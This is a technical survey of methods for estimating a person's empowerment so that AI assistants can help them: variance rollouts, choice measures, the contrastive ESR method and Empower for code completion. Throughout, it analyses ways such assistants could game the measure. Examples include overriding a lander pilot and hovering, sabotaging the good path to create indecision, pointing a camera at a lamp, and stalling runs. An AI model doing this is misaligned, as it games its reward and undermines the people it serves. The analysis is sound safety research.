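Noise raises the variance, just as wind raised the entropy at the junction. Suppose that at the crossing, the person can stay put or cross a road 10 metres wide. Choosing at random puts them at 0 or 10 metres with equal probability, so the variance is 25, and they have 1 bit of influence. In traffic, cars force the person to 0 or 20 metres with equal probability, whatever the person does. The variance there is 100, so a wheelchair that maximised variance would head into the traffic, even though the person has no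 influence there.

Counting doesn't solve this, because both situations have two end states and so score 1 bit. Salge and colleagues intended their count only for deterministic worlds. Du and colleagues list noise that varies between states as a limitation of the variance estimate. An assistant could separate the effects of choice from those of chance by simulating each action sequence several times and checking how much the results vary when the actions stay the same. But that would take many more rollouts and lose much of the method's speed, which is its main advantage.

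### When the person and the assistant share the controls

In the grid, the person and the assistant move separately, so the simulated random steps are the person's. In the lander game, they share one craft. The person enters commands, which the assistant can pass on or replace. The rollouts apply random actions directly to the lander, so they measure how far its controls can move it, whoever uses them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the person's and the assistant's empowerment are "coupled" in this task.

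Suppose the random actions end at positions 0 and 10, giving a variance of 25. The score is the same whether the assistant passes on every command or ignores them all, but in the second case the person has no influence. An assistant can therefore score well by keeping the lander easy to manoeuvre while giving the person little say in where it goes. Du and colleagues expected the bonus to help because a stable lander is easier to fly, which is plausible, but stability helps the person only if the assistant passes on their commands. In the method they built on, a separate rule lets the assistant override a command only if it expects the command to do worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

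The same reviewer also asked whether the bonus would reward the assistant for preventing the lander from landing. Near the landing site, more rollouts end on the ground in about the same place, so the variance falls just as the person is about to succeed. Du and colleagues found that when the bonus carried too much weight in training, the assistant did tend to override the person and hover.

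## Estimating options from observed movement

An assistant without a simulator can still watch where a person goes. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three measures of another agent's "choice", meaning how many different states it can reach. All three depend only on that agent's behavior. The person in their experiments is always a simulated agent, called the leader.

### Three measures of choice

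*Discrete choice* is the number of states the person can be in after *n* steps:

$$DC_n(s) = \left|\{s' : P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid s) > 0\}\right|$$

This resembles the rollout count, except that the person follows their own policy instead of moving at random. A state the person's habits never lead to doesn't count, even if they could easily reach it.

*Entropic choice* is the entropy of the same distribution, so it also depends on how likely each state is:

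$$EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s) = -\sum_{s'} P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid s)\,\log_2 P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid s)$$

*Immediate choice* leaves out future states altogether. It is the entropy of the person's next action:

$$IC(s) = H(A^H \mid s) = -\sum_{a} \pi_H(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi_H(a \mid s)$$

Entropic choice can't exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal only when every reachable state is equally likely. *Alternative Entropy Bounds for Perfect Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* (2026) lists this standard result among the basic properties of entropy. When the states aren't equally likely, the two can differ widely. Suppose a person walking down a corridor turns into a side room one time in a hundred. Discrete choice is 2, and its logarithm is 1 bit, but entropic choice is only 0.08 bits. If the side room is a fire exit, discrete choice better reflects its importance. If the one visit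 was a sensor error, discrete choice includes a room the person can't enter, while entropic choice barely changes.

### From observed steps to a transition matrix

To calculate the first two measures, the assistant needs the probability of each future state. Franzmeyer and colleagues get these probabilities from observed frequencies. The assistant counts how often the person went from state *i* to state *j* in one step, and divides by the number of times it saw the person leave or stay in *i*:

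$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}$$

The result is a transition matrix with one row for each starting state. Raising the matrix to the *n*th power gives the probabilities *n* steps ahead. Discrete choice is the number of entries above zero in the current state's row of this new matrix, and entropic choice is the entropy of that row.

Suppose a corridor has three cells in a row, A, B and C, with a door between B and C that the assistant controls. The person can step left, step right or stay. The assistant watches 40 steps from B with the door open, and the person goes to A on 10 of them, stays on 10 and goes to C on 20. With the door shut, the person still tries to enter C on 20 steps out of 40 but stays in B each time. After similar observations in the other cells, the two matrices are:

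$$T_{\text{open}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{shut}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the person is in A, the door makes no difference one step ahead, because the first rows are identical. Either way there are two possible states and 1 bit of entropy. The difference appears in the first row of the squared matrices:

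| Door | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Discrete choice | Entropic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.56 bits |
| Shut | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 2 | 0.95 bits |

On both measures, an assistant that looks two steps ahead has a reason to open the door, although it doesn't know whether the person wants to go to C.

The assistant needs to see only the person's positions, while the estimator in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also needs the person's actions. The paper lists this requirement as one of its main limitations, because actions can be hard to observe in practice.

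The assistant can learn the value of an open door only after it has seen the person near one. If the door has always been shut, the assistant has no observations to fill in the matrix for the open door. A simulator would let the assistant try opening it. The matrix also grows quickly. If the state records where both the person and the assistant are on a grid of 100 cells, there are 10,000 states and 100 million entries. Most of these are zero, but the assistant still needs enough observations to fill in the rest.

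Raising the matrix to a power also assumes that the person's next step depends only on the current state. In a corridor of five cells that people always cross from end to end without turning round, equally often in each direction, half of the observed steps from each inner cell go left and half go right. For a person in the middle cell, the squared matrix gives a one in four chance of reaching each end and a one in two chance of returning to the middle, which makes three states and 1.5 bits. In fact, nobody turns back, so there are two states and 1 bit. If the assistant also saw which way this person was walking, there would be one state and 0 bits. Adding the person's previous position to the state would correct the prediction. But people are free to turn round, so the 1.5-bit estimate happens to be closer to what they could do.

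### Separating the person's options from the assistant's actions

The assistant's unpredictability can look like the person's choice, even if the assistant records only the person's position. Suppose the person in B always tries to step right, and the assistant opens or shuts the door at random each time. They end up in B half the time and in C the other half, so the entropy of their position is 1 bit, although they did the same thing every time.

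Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy with the assistant's actions over the same *n* steps taken as given:

$$EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s,\, a^R_t, \ldots, a^R_{t+n-1})$$

Here *a^R* is an action of the assistant. Once the assistant's action at the door is known, the person's next position is certain, so entropic choice is zero. By the chain rule for entropy, the formula equals the joint entropy of the assistant's actions and the future state, minus the entropy of the assistant's actions. An assistant that acts more randomly increases both terms, so it gains nothing from the randomness itself. This conditional entropy is also still linked to counting states. *Alternative Entropy Bounds for Perfect Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* includes a lemma which implies that the entropy can't exceed the average, over the assistant's possible actions, of the logarithm of the number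 of states the person can still reach.

As written, the formula requires the assistant to consider every sequence of actions it might take, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that the assistant stays where it is for all *n* steps. The assistant then needs one matrix for each situation it might be in, such as "door open" or "door shut", rather than one for each sequence.

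The assumption gives the assistant's present position too much weight. An assistant passing through a narrow doorway counts as blocking it for the whole horizon, which gives the assistant a useful reason to get out of the way. But if the assistant has to walk to a switch to open a door, the door counts as shut until the assistant presses the switch. The estimate leaves out help that is on its way, so the assistant's training has to make up for that by taking later scores into account.

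Conditioning removes only the assistant's own randomness. Wind and other people still raise entropic choice without giving the person any control. *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the first version of Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's (2025) paper on bystanders, notes that the choice measures assume that only the person's own actions affect which states they can reach. A bystander who sometimes blocks a hallway breaks that assumption. If the person always tries to walk through and succeeds half the time, entropic choice one step ahead is 1 bit, all of it produced by the bystander.

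### When the measures agree

Immediate choice is much cheaper than the other two, because it needs no matrix and no look ahead. It equals one-step entropic choice under two conditions: each action has a certain result, and no two actions lead to the same state. The reason is an identity, in which *S′* is the next state:

$$H(A^H \mid s) - H(S' \mid s) = H(A^H \mid s, S') - H(S' \mid s, A^H)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the next state always reveals which action the person took. The second is zero if the action always determines the next state. In a grid with free space on all sides, both are zero.

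The corridor shows what happens when one condition fails. The person in B steps left 25% of the time, stays 25% of the time and steps right 50% of the time, so immediate choice is 1.5 bits. With the door open, one-step entropic choice is also 1.5 bits. With the door shut, staying and stepping right both leave the person in B, so entropic choice falls to 0.81 bits. Immediate choice stays at 1.5 bits because the person still tries to step right half the time. Its formula doesn't include the environment, so shutting the door changes immediate choice only if the person behaves differently, for example by no longer walking into the door.

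If the environment is deterministic given the assistant's actions, entropic choice equals effective empowerment computed over the person's whole sequence of *n* actions. The version in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* covers a single action, so in such an environment it equals entropic choice one step ahead but generally not further. For the person in A with the door open, entropic choice two steps ahead is 1.56 bits. The first action accounts for 0.31 bits of this, and the second accounts for the other 1.25 bits.

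If the assistant estimates discrete choice from observed steps, the estimate leaves out anything the person never does, as effective empowerment does. Its logarithm can therefore fall short of capacity even in a deterministic world, and reaches capacity only if the assistant has seen the person use every available route.

### What the larger experiments measured

In principle, an assistant can estimate these measures from observation alone, but the larger experiments didn't test this. In the foraging game, where agents gather food, and in Tag, where other agents chase the one being helped, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice from the helped agent's own policy. The assistant's training signal therefore used the exact probabilities of that agent's next actions. The results in these games are still evidence about what happens when an assistant increases immediate choice.

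A real person provides no such list of probabilities, and observed frequencies are a poor substitute when there are few observations. If a person has five equally likely actions in some state, immediate choice there is 2.32 bits. An estimate from ten observations of that state is on average about 0.3 bits too low, and an estimate from a single observation is always zero. In a large environment, the person may never be in exactly the same state twice, so the assistant would need a model that generalises from similar states. The estimate would then depend on how well that model predicts the person.

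Franzmeyer and colleagues checked whether immediate choice is related to success by comparing its value when the helped agent was doing well and when the agent was not. Immediate choice was higher in both games when the agent was doing well.

In Tag, this is plausibly because an agent with a pursuer close behind may have only one good direction to run, while an agent in open space can go almost anywhere. A competent policy would nearly always choose the same action in the first case and vary its actions in the second. But the check shows only that immediate choice and success tend to occur together. An assistant that tries to raise immediate choice may find a way to do so that doesn't lead to success.

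### The problem of indecision

One such way is to make the person undecided. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (Galvin, 2014), which Franzmeyer and colleagues cite for the link between entropy and counting, informally describes entropy as expected surprise, or degree of randomness. Someone who knows what they want and how to get it acts predictably, so their immediate choice is low.

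A noisily rational person is at a fork where a step left leads to their goal and has value 1, while a step right has value 0. With β = 3, they go left 95% of the time, so immediate choice is 0.28 bits. If the assistant ruins the left-hand path, both steps have value 0, the person picks at random, and immediate choice rises to 1 bit. The assistant has more than tripled its score by destroying the only good route, and it would have got the same score by opening a second good route on the right. One-step entropic choice rises by the same amount in both cases, while discrete choice stays at 2.

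The comparison in Tag and foraging is a partial answer, since trouble in those games coincided with low immediate choice. But the assistant may have had little opportunity to exploit the weakness because, as Yang and colleagues point out, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested assistants that could only move around the environment, not change its layout. An assistant that can move walls, hide signs or give misleading advice has more ways to make a person hesitate.

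A more direct solution is to ignore how decisive the person is. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes what an agent could do if free to choose any action from what its goals and preferences lead it to do. Immediate choice measures the second, although an assistant uses it as a proxy for the first. Yang and colleagues calculate discrete and entropic choice for a person who picks every action equally often. At the fork, one-step entropic choice is then 1 bit whether or not the left-hand path is intact, so hesitation doesn't raise it. The score falls if the assistant looks further ahead and the ruined path leads nowhere.

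This solution doesn't work for immediate choice, which would then equal the logarithm of the number of actions in every state and so couldn't guide the assistant. It also loses some of the advantage of observation, because Yang and colleagues obtain the future states from simulated rollouts. An assistant could instead learn from its records what each action does in each state and then weight all actions equally. To do that, it would have to observe the person's actions as well as their positions, and the person would have to have tried every action.

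One can also argue that uncertainty is not a defect in a measure of freedom. In *The nature and measurement of freedom* (1996), the philosopher Patrick Suppes describes freedom and uncertainty as "inextricably entwined" and measures them by the entropy rate of a process, the average new uncertainty it produces at each step in the long run. His examples include markets and elections. In *Rationality, Habits and Freedom*, he also proposes entropy as the natural measure of individual free choice, though he supplements it with other measures. An election whose result everyone knows in advance does seem less free than an open one. But this supports using entropy only to describe people whom nobody is trying to make uncertain, since confusing voters to make an election close would not make it freer.

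Suppes's measure also covers a long run of choices, which suggests a better defence. Suppose the person at the fork wants to go left on half of mornings and right on the other half, and the assistant pools its observations without knowing the goal. The person then goes left half the time, and immediate choice is already at its maximum of 1 bit. If the assistant ruins the left-hand path, the person picks at random on the mornings when they want to go left but still goes right on nearly all the others. Their overall share of left turns falls to 27% and immediate choice falls to 0.85 bits, so sabotage now lowers the score. Pooled observation can therefore be safer than direct access to a policy that reflects the person's current goal.

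The protection depends on how varied the person's goals are. If they want to go left on nine mornings out of ten, pooled immediate choice rises from 0.58 bits with the path intact to 0.99 bits after the assistant ruins it.

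## Learning a person's influence with contrastive representations

Counting a person's movements fails when the same state rarely recurs, as when an assistant sees a kitchen through a camera. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the counts with neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar states. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates effective empowerment from recorded states and actions, without a simulator. ESR estimates how much the person's action changes the probability of a future state without first estimating that probability.

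### The successor measure

ESR draws the horizon at random, so it needs a distribution over future states that combines all horizons. This is the successor measure:

$$\rho(s^+ \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\, P(S_{t+k} = s^+ \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

Here *a* is the action at the current step, and everyone follows their usual policy afterward. Averaging over *a* gives the successor measure of the state alone. In the corridor with cells A, B and C, a person who starts in A with the door open has no chance of being in C after one step and a 25% chance after two. With γ = 0.5, the successor measure assigns a probability of 41% to A, 44% to B and 15% to C.

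Dividing the measure by 1 − γ gives the value of a policy to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in *s⁺* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, *Three Steps at a Time*, 2026). Methods that teach robots to reach goals can therefore also estimate influence, and ESR borrows heavily from them.

Instead of adding up the series, the assistant samples a future state from a recorded run. It picks a step, draws a number *K* from the geometric distribution and looks up the state *K* steps later. With γ = 0.9, it picks the next state 10% of the time and a state more than ten steps away 35% of the time.

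### Three encoders and a matching test

ESR trains three encoders, which are neural networks that each turn their input into a vector of 100 numbers:

- φ(*s*, *a^R*, *a^H*) takes the current state and the current actions of both the assistant and the person.
- φ′(*s*, *a^R*) takes the state and the assistant's action but not the person's.
- ψ(*s⁺*) takes a future state.

The method scores how well a moment and a future fit together by taking the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training raises the score of futures that followed a moment and lowers the score of futures taken from elsewhere in the data. This comparison is why the method is called contrastive.

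For each update, the assistant draws *N* recorded moments and one future state for each. Let *x_i* be the vector for moment *i* and *y_i* the vector for its future. ESR maximises the symmetrised InfoNCE objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The fraction in the first term is the probability that the model picks the correct future in a multiple-choice test, given moment *i* and all *N* futures in the batch. The second term reverses the test and has the model match future *i* to the moment it followed. With four candidates, a score of 2 for the correct pair and 0 for the others gives the correct answer a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for guessing. ESR applies the objective once to φ and ψ and once to φ′ and ψ, then adds the results.

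### From scores to mutual information

Suppose an ideal model sees one moment and *N* candidate futures. The true future comes from the distribution that follows this moment, and the others come from P(*s⁺*), the distribution of future states across all the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate is the true one is proportional to the ratio of its probabilities under these two distributions. The model's own probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the score. The two agree only if each score equals the logarithm of the ratio, apart from a leftover term:

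$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^\top\psi(s^+) = \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(s^+)}$$

$$\phi'(s,a^R)^\top\psi(s^+) = \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(s^+)}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(*s⁺*):

$$\left(\phi-\phi'\right)^\top\psi(s^+) = \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s,a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

The first term on the right is the log ratio from the definition of effective empowerment, conditioned on the assistant's current action. Averaging it over the person's actions and the futures that follow gives the conditional mutual information between those actions and futures.

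For example, a person at a fork goes left or right with equal probability. The floor is slippery, so they end up in the room they chose 80% of the time and in the other room 20% of the time, and they stay where they end up. Suppose each room makes up 10% of the future states in the data, and that both leftover terms are zero. If the person goes left, the scores are:

| Where the person ends up | Probability | Score with the person's action | Score without it | Difference |
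|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0.8 | log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 | log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Right room | 0.2 | log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 | log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 | −0.92 |

The average difference is 0.193 nats, since the logarithms are natural. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the person has 0.28 bits of influence. Going right gives the same result.

Suppose the assistant leaves a crate in the way, and the person ends up in the room they chose only 55% of the time. The differences shrink to 0.095 and −0.105, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The person still reaches both rooms about equally often, but the crate removes 97% of their measured influence.

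### The training loop

The difference between the two scores becomes the assistant's reward, where *g* is a sampled future state:

$$r(s,a^R,a^H) = \left(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\right)^\top\psi(g)$$

The assistant then repeats four steps:

1. It acts alongside the person for one run and stores the states and actions in a replay buffer, which holds past experience.
2. It draws moments from the buffer, samples a future state for each and updates the three encoders.
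3. It calculates rewards from the encoders and updates its policy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward over time.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the new policy.

The algorithm lists the person's policy as an input, but the assistant only needs the person to act and never has access to the probabilities behind their choices.

The assistant has to keep updating the encoders because its own behaviour affects the person's influence. But the buffer still holds runs from earlier versions of the assistant. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots that must reach goals without falling, states that contrastive training on a buffer learns the futures produced by all the policies that filled it. An assistant that has just learned to clear the fork may therefore underestimate the person's influence until new runs outnumber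 the old ones.

### When the leftover terms cancel

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats *C*₁ and *C*₂ as constants that don't affect which policy is best. Whether this holds depends on the loss. The first half of the objective compares futures for one moment at a time, so adding the same number to all of that moment's scores does not change it. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which developed the approach for robots that pursue goals, notes that the best scores under such a loss include an arbitrary function of the state and action.

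In ESR, an arbitrary function would shift each state's estimate by its own amount. If the leftover term were −0.1 nats when the fork is clear and +0.1 when the crate is in the way, the estimates would be 0.093 and 0.105 nats, so the assistant would prefer to leave the crate there.

The second half of the objective prevents this in principle. It compares moments for one future at a time, so it allows only an error that depends on the future alone. An error that satisfies both halves can depend on neither the moment nor the future, so it must be the same number everywhere. The symmetrised loss therefore makes *C*₁ and *C*₂ constant if training finds the best possible scores and the encoders can represent them. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) found little difference between the one-sided and symmetrised losses, but it compared how well agents explored, not how accurate an estimate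 was.

Training only approximates these ideal scores. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the same subtraction to measure how much influence a language model has when it plays text games or operates websites. They write the leftover terms as functions of the state and action, and warn that their difference may not average to zero with finite batches or imperfect training. Their estimate averaged −0.094 bits when the model typed an invalid username or password, which must be an error because the true average log ratio can't be negative for any given action.

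Still, the estimates were informative. Song and colleagues tested them on text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. They then reworded the descriptions so that many different sentences could describe the same position. The learned estimate was typically off by 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting, which treats each different sentence as a new state.

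This is more direct evidence for the estimator than the assistance experiments, which mainly tested whether the trained assistant was helpful. But Song and colleagues measured agents that weren't trying to change the estimate. An assistant trained on the estimate will look for states where it is high, and in some of those states the estimate will be wrong.

Even a leftover that is truly constant can matter if the assistant can affect how long a run lasts. A leftover of +0.1 nats per step adds the same total to every run of equal length, but if the run ends when the person reaches their goal, each step of delay adds another 0.1 nats to the assistant's total.

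Two methods control the leftover terms directly. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty that pushes the arbitrary function toward a constant. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, add a "none of these" answer to the matching test and include cases where it is correct. The model can then no longer raise all its scores together, because that would make "none of these" less likely. They prove that the best scores equal the log ratio, with no unknown constant.

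In their tests, this change gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information but no improvement when they used the learned vectors for other tasks. ESR could benefit from the change because it uses the scores as an estimate.

Ryu and colleagues also explain why the value of the InfoNCE objective is a poor estimate of information. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, and it is too low even when the true value is within that limit. If the true value is 2 bits, the objective can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. ESR avoids this particular limit because its reward comes from the scores.

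Another approach is to learn the difference directly. In *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), one model learns a score from part of the input, and a second model then learns only the correction needed for the rest. For an assistant, the first score would leave out the person's action, and the correction would be the log ratio. A term that depends on the state and action would remain, so this approach would also need one of the other fixes.

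### The average outcome and the furthest one

The paper's remark that mutual information is the distance to the furthest outcome holds, as the junction showed, only when the person's policy achieves capacity. In general, mutual information is an average weighted by that policy:

$$I(A^H; S^+ \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\, D_{KL}\big(\rho(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

*D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. When a policy achieves capacity, every action it uses has the same divergence and no other action has a larger one, so the average equals the maximum.

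Suppose the person at the clear fork goes left 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.01 nats for left and 0.64 for right, and the mutual information is 0.07. As right turns become rarer, their divergence approaches 0.83 nats and the mutual information approaches zero. If the remark were true for every policy, people would have more influence over the future the less often they used one of their options.

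The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm. ESR averages its reward over the actions the person took, so it estimates the weighted average.

### Two variations on the reward

Leaving the assistant's current action out of the encoders' inputs made learning worse. The paper suggests that including this action, besides reducing noise, may make it easier to pick out the true future.

The fork example supports this explanation. Suppose the assistant leaves the crate in the way half the time. With the assistant's action as an input, the average reward is 0.28 bits when the path is clear and 0.01 bits when it is blocked. Without that input, perfect scores would give 0.22 and −0.04 bits. The reward for clearing the path is higher by 0.27 bits with the input and 0.26 bits without it, so an assistant with perfect scores would learn to clear the path either way. In this case at least, the input would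 help mainly by making the scores easier to learn.

The second variation deals with the randomness of the reward. At the clear fork, the reward is either 0.47 or −0.92 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.55, nearly three times the average of 0.193. The assistant would need about 830 samples to get the standard error down to 10% of the average. The paper therefore derived a formula for the average reward that needs no sampled future. It assumes that the vectors ψ, taken over all the data, follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1 in every direction. Weighting each future by how likely it is after the current actions moves the centre of the curve from zero to φ, and the average reward becomes:

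$$C_1\, e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}\,(\phi-\phi')^\top\phi$$

This version worked less well than sampling. The paper attributes that to the extra structure the assumption imposes on the vectors.

Treating *C*₁ as constant may also have contributed. Because probabilities add up to one, the bell-curve assumption implies that *C*₁ equals exp(−‖φ‖²/2), which is constant only if every vector φ has the same length. If the lengths differ and the assistant still treats *C*₁ as constant, the exponential factor is about 7 for a vector of length 2 and nearly 3,000 for one of length 4. Using the correct values of *C*₁ and *C*₂ removes the exponential, and the average log ratio becomes half the squared distance between φ and φ′. This reward is much more stable and is never negative.

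### What the assistant has to observe

ESR needs a log of the person's actions, and errors in that log distort the estimate. A game controller records every command, but an assistant that watches someone walk through a kitchen has to work out from video what they were trying to do. If it mislabels one action in ten at the clear fork, the person's measured influence falls from 0.28 to 0.17 bits.

The method also assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant that can restrict what it observes could engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. For example, it could point its camera at a lamp that the person switches on and off instead of at the hallway where the person is stuck.

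A similar problem arises when the state includes trivial details. In a customer service test that every model nearly always failed, Song and colleagues found that the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment. These models kept trying to use software tools in invalid ways, and the resulting variety of error messages counted as influence.

The assistant also has to learn by trial and error with the person it is helping. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used simulated people, who don't get tired or annoyed. Its training curves cover about 250,000 steps in grids with two obstacles and more than 1.5 million in grids with ten. At one step per second without a break, a real person would need nearly three days for the easiest grids and more than 17 days for the hardest.

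### Learning from older runs

Other methods could reduce the need for fresh runs by using a recursive form of the successor measure:

$$\rho(s^+ \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(S_{t+1}=s^+ \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(s^+ \mid S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})\right]$$

*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) combines this recursion with InfoNCE, and *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses it in a different kind of model. Training takes the next state from the recorded data and the next action from the policy being evaluated, so a different policy can have generated the data.

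*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) applies the idea to empowerment. Its main observation is that effective empowerment depends on a policy only through the policy's successor measures, so an agent can estimate effective empowerment from stored data. The method also trains the policy to increase its effective empowerment until it approaches capacity. If this worked for assistance, it would weaken the argument that, because the assistant has data only on what the person currently does, only effective empowerment is practical.

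However, that paper is about an agent's own empowerment, and an agent knows its own policy. An assistant would know its own new policy but would have to predict what the person would do next. Old runs can provide that prediction only if people behave the same way with the new assistant as with the old one. Someone who has given up on a jammed door may start using it once the assistant clears it, and the old runs would contain no examples of that. ESR avoids the problem by collecting new runs, which takes the person's time.

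### Runs that end early and actions that work together

Li and colleagues found a flaw in how contrastive methods sample futures when a run can end in failure. If a robot falls two steps from now and γ = 0.9, only 19% of its successor measure comes before the fall. The usual procedure samples from those two steps as if they were the robot's whole future. A safe action and a dangerous one can then look alike if they lead to the same places at first.

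Their correction gives less weight in training to moments shortly before a failure, and adds the logarithm of the surviving fraction to the score. In nine of twelve simulated robot tasks, the corrected method spent much more time at the goal than the original did, and in the other three it spent about as much or more. An assistant that sampled futures in the usual way would miss some of a person's influence over whether they fall.

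A second advance was to give the encoder a sequence of actions instead of one. Korniak and colleagues found that using three actions increased success at reaching goals by 32% in robot manipulation tasks with stored data and by 93% in tasks where the robot collected its own. They also measured how often the model matched a moment to its true future. Compared with a model that received only the state, adding one action raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding a sequence of 30 raised it by about 9.5.

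The small gain from one action suggests that ESR's reward may be hard to estimate accurately. If most of the score depends on the state, the reward is a small difference between two large numbers, and modest errors in either can be larger than the reward itself. Using several of the person's actions would make the difference larger and would also capture influence that depends on a combination of actions, such as entering a door code.

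Longer sequences bring back the problem of common causes. Suppose a gust pushes a person one cell left or right, and they always take their next step in the direction it pushed them. Their final position can be worked out from that step, so a sequence that includes it has 1 bit of mutual information with the final position, even though the gust determined both. When actions are considered one at a time, the state before the step already includes the effect of the gust, so the person's measured influence is zero. An estimator that uses sequences would also have to take the intermediate states into account, as directed information does.

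## Estimating a writer's influence from the predictability of text

ESR needs many new runs with the person it is helping, but an assistant that helps people write can start from existing text. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* does this for programmers with a method called Empower, which needs no simulator, user ratings or trial and error. Its only tool is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word, part of a word or symbol).

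The state is the text so far. In each turn, the assistant suggests a continuation, and the person accepts or rejects it, then writes more.

### Influence as surprise

Empower starts from effective empowerment with γ = 0, so it looks only one step ahead. If *A^H* is the next token the person writes and *S⁺* is the text that results, then

$$I(A^H; S^+ \mid s) = H(A^H \mid s) - H(A^H \mid s, S^+) \le H(A^H \mid s)$$

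The term after the minus sign can't be negative, so the person's influence is at most the entropy of their next token.

To calculate that entropy, the assistant would need the probability of every token the person might have written. A text shows only the one they did write. Empower therefore uses the negative log probability of that token, often called its surprisal:

$$\hat{H} = -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(a^H \mid s)$$

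Here π̂ is the language model's probability, which stands in for the person's own. Suppose a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits when they write the common token and 3.32 bits when they write the rare one. Each estimate is wrong on its own, but over many samples they average 0.47 bits, provided that the model's probabilities match the programmer's.

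### Choosing the training examples

Empower uses this estimate to decide how much text the assistant should learn to write at once:

1. Pick a finished program at random and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have the language model calculate the surprisal of each token that came next.
3. Add up the surprisals until the total reaches a threshold, η, and keep the tokens before that point.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly those tokens when it sees the text before the cut.

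If the cut comes after token *n*, the number of tokens to keep is

$$i^* = \max\left\{i : -\sum_{k=1}^{i} \log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+k} \mid \ell_{1:n+k-1}) < \eta\right\}$$

where ℓ is the program's text. Suppose a programmer has typed `for i`, the start of a loop, and went on to write `in range(n`. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the calculation might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Running total (bits) | Probability of everything so far |
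|---|---|---|---|---|
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| `range` | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| `(` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| `n` | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The fourth token would take the total past 0.32, so the training example stops after the bracket. The assistant learns to write `in range(` and let the programmer specify how many times the loop runs.

Adding surprisals is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a total below 0.32 bits means that the model gave the whole suggestion a probability above 80%. A suggestion can be up to 22 tokens long if every token has a probability of 99%, but only four if each has a probability of 95%.

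The assistant itself, before training, calculates the probabilities. It already assigns the chosen text a high probability, so it probably learns mainly where to stop. The method can use any human writing, but in the experiments another language model, Gemma, wrote the programs by attempting each of 4,138 competitive programming problems once. The training set included failed attempts.

The model that scored the programs was given only the code, not the problem the code was supposed to solve. A model given the problem could predict many of the programmer's decisions, and the assistant would then learn to make them. Without the problem, the model has to spread its probability over the different things a programmer might be trying to do, so the measured unpredictability of the code partly reflects differences between goals. A writer who knows exactly what they want can therefore still have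 a high measured influence, as in the example of the person who walks to a different cell each morning.

### Why the assistant should write the predictable part

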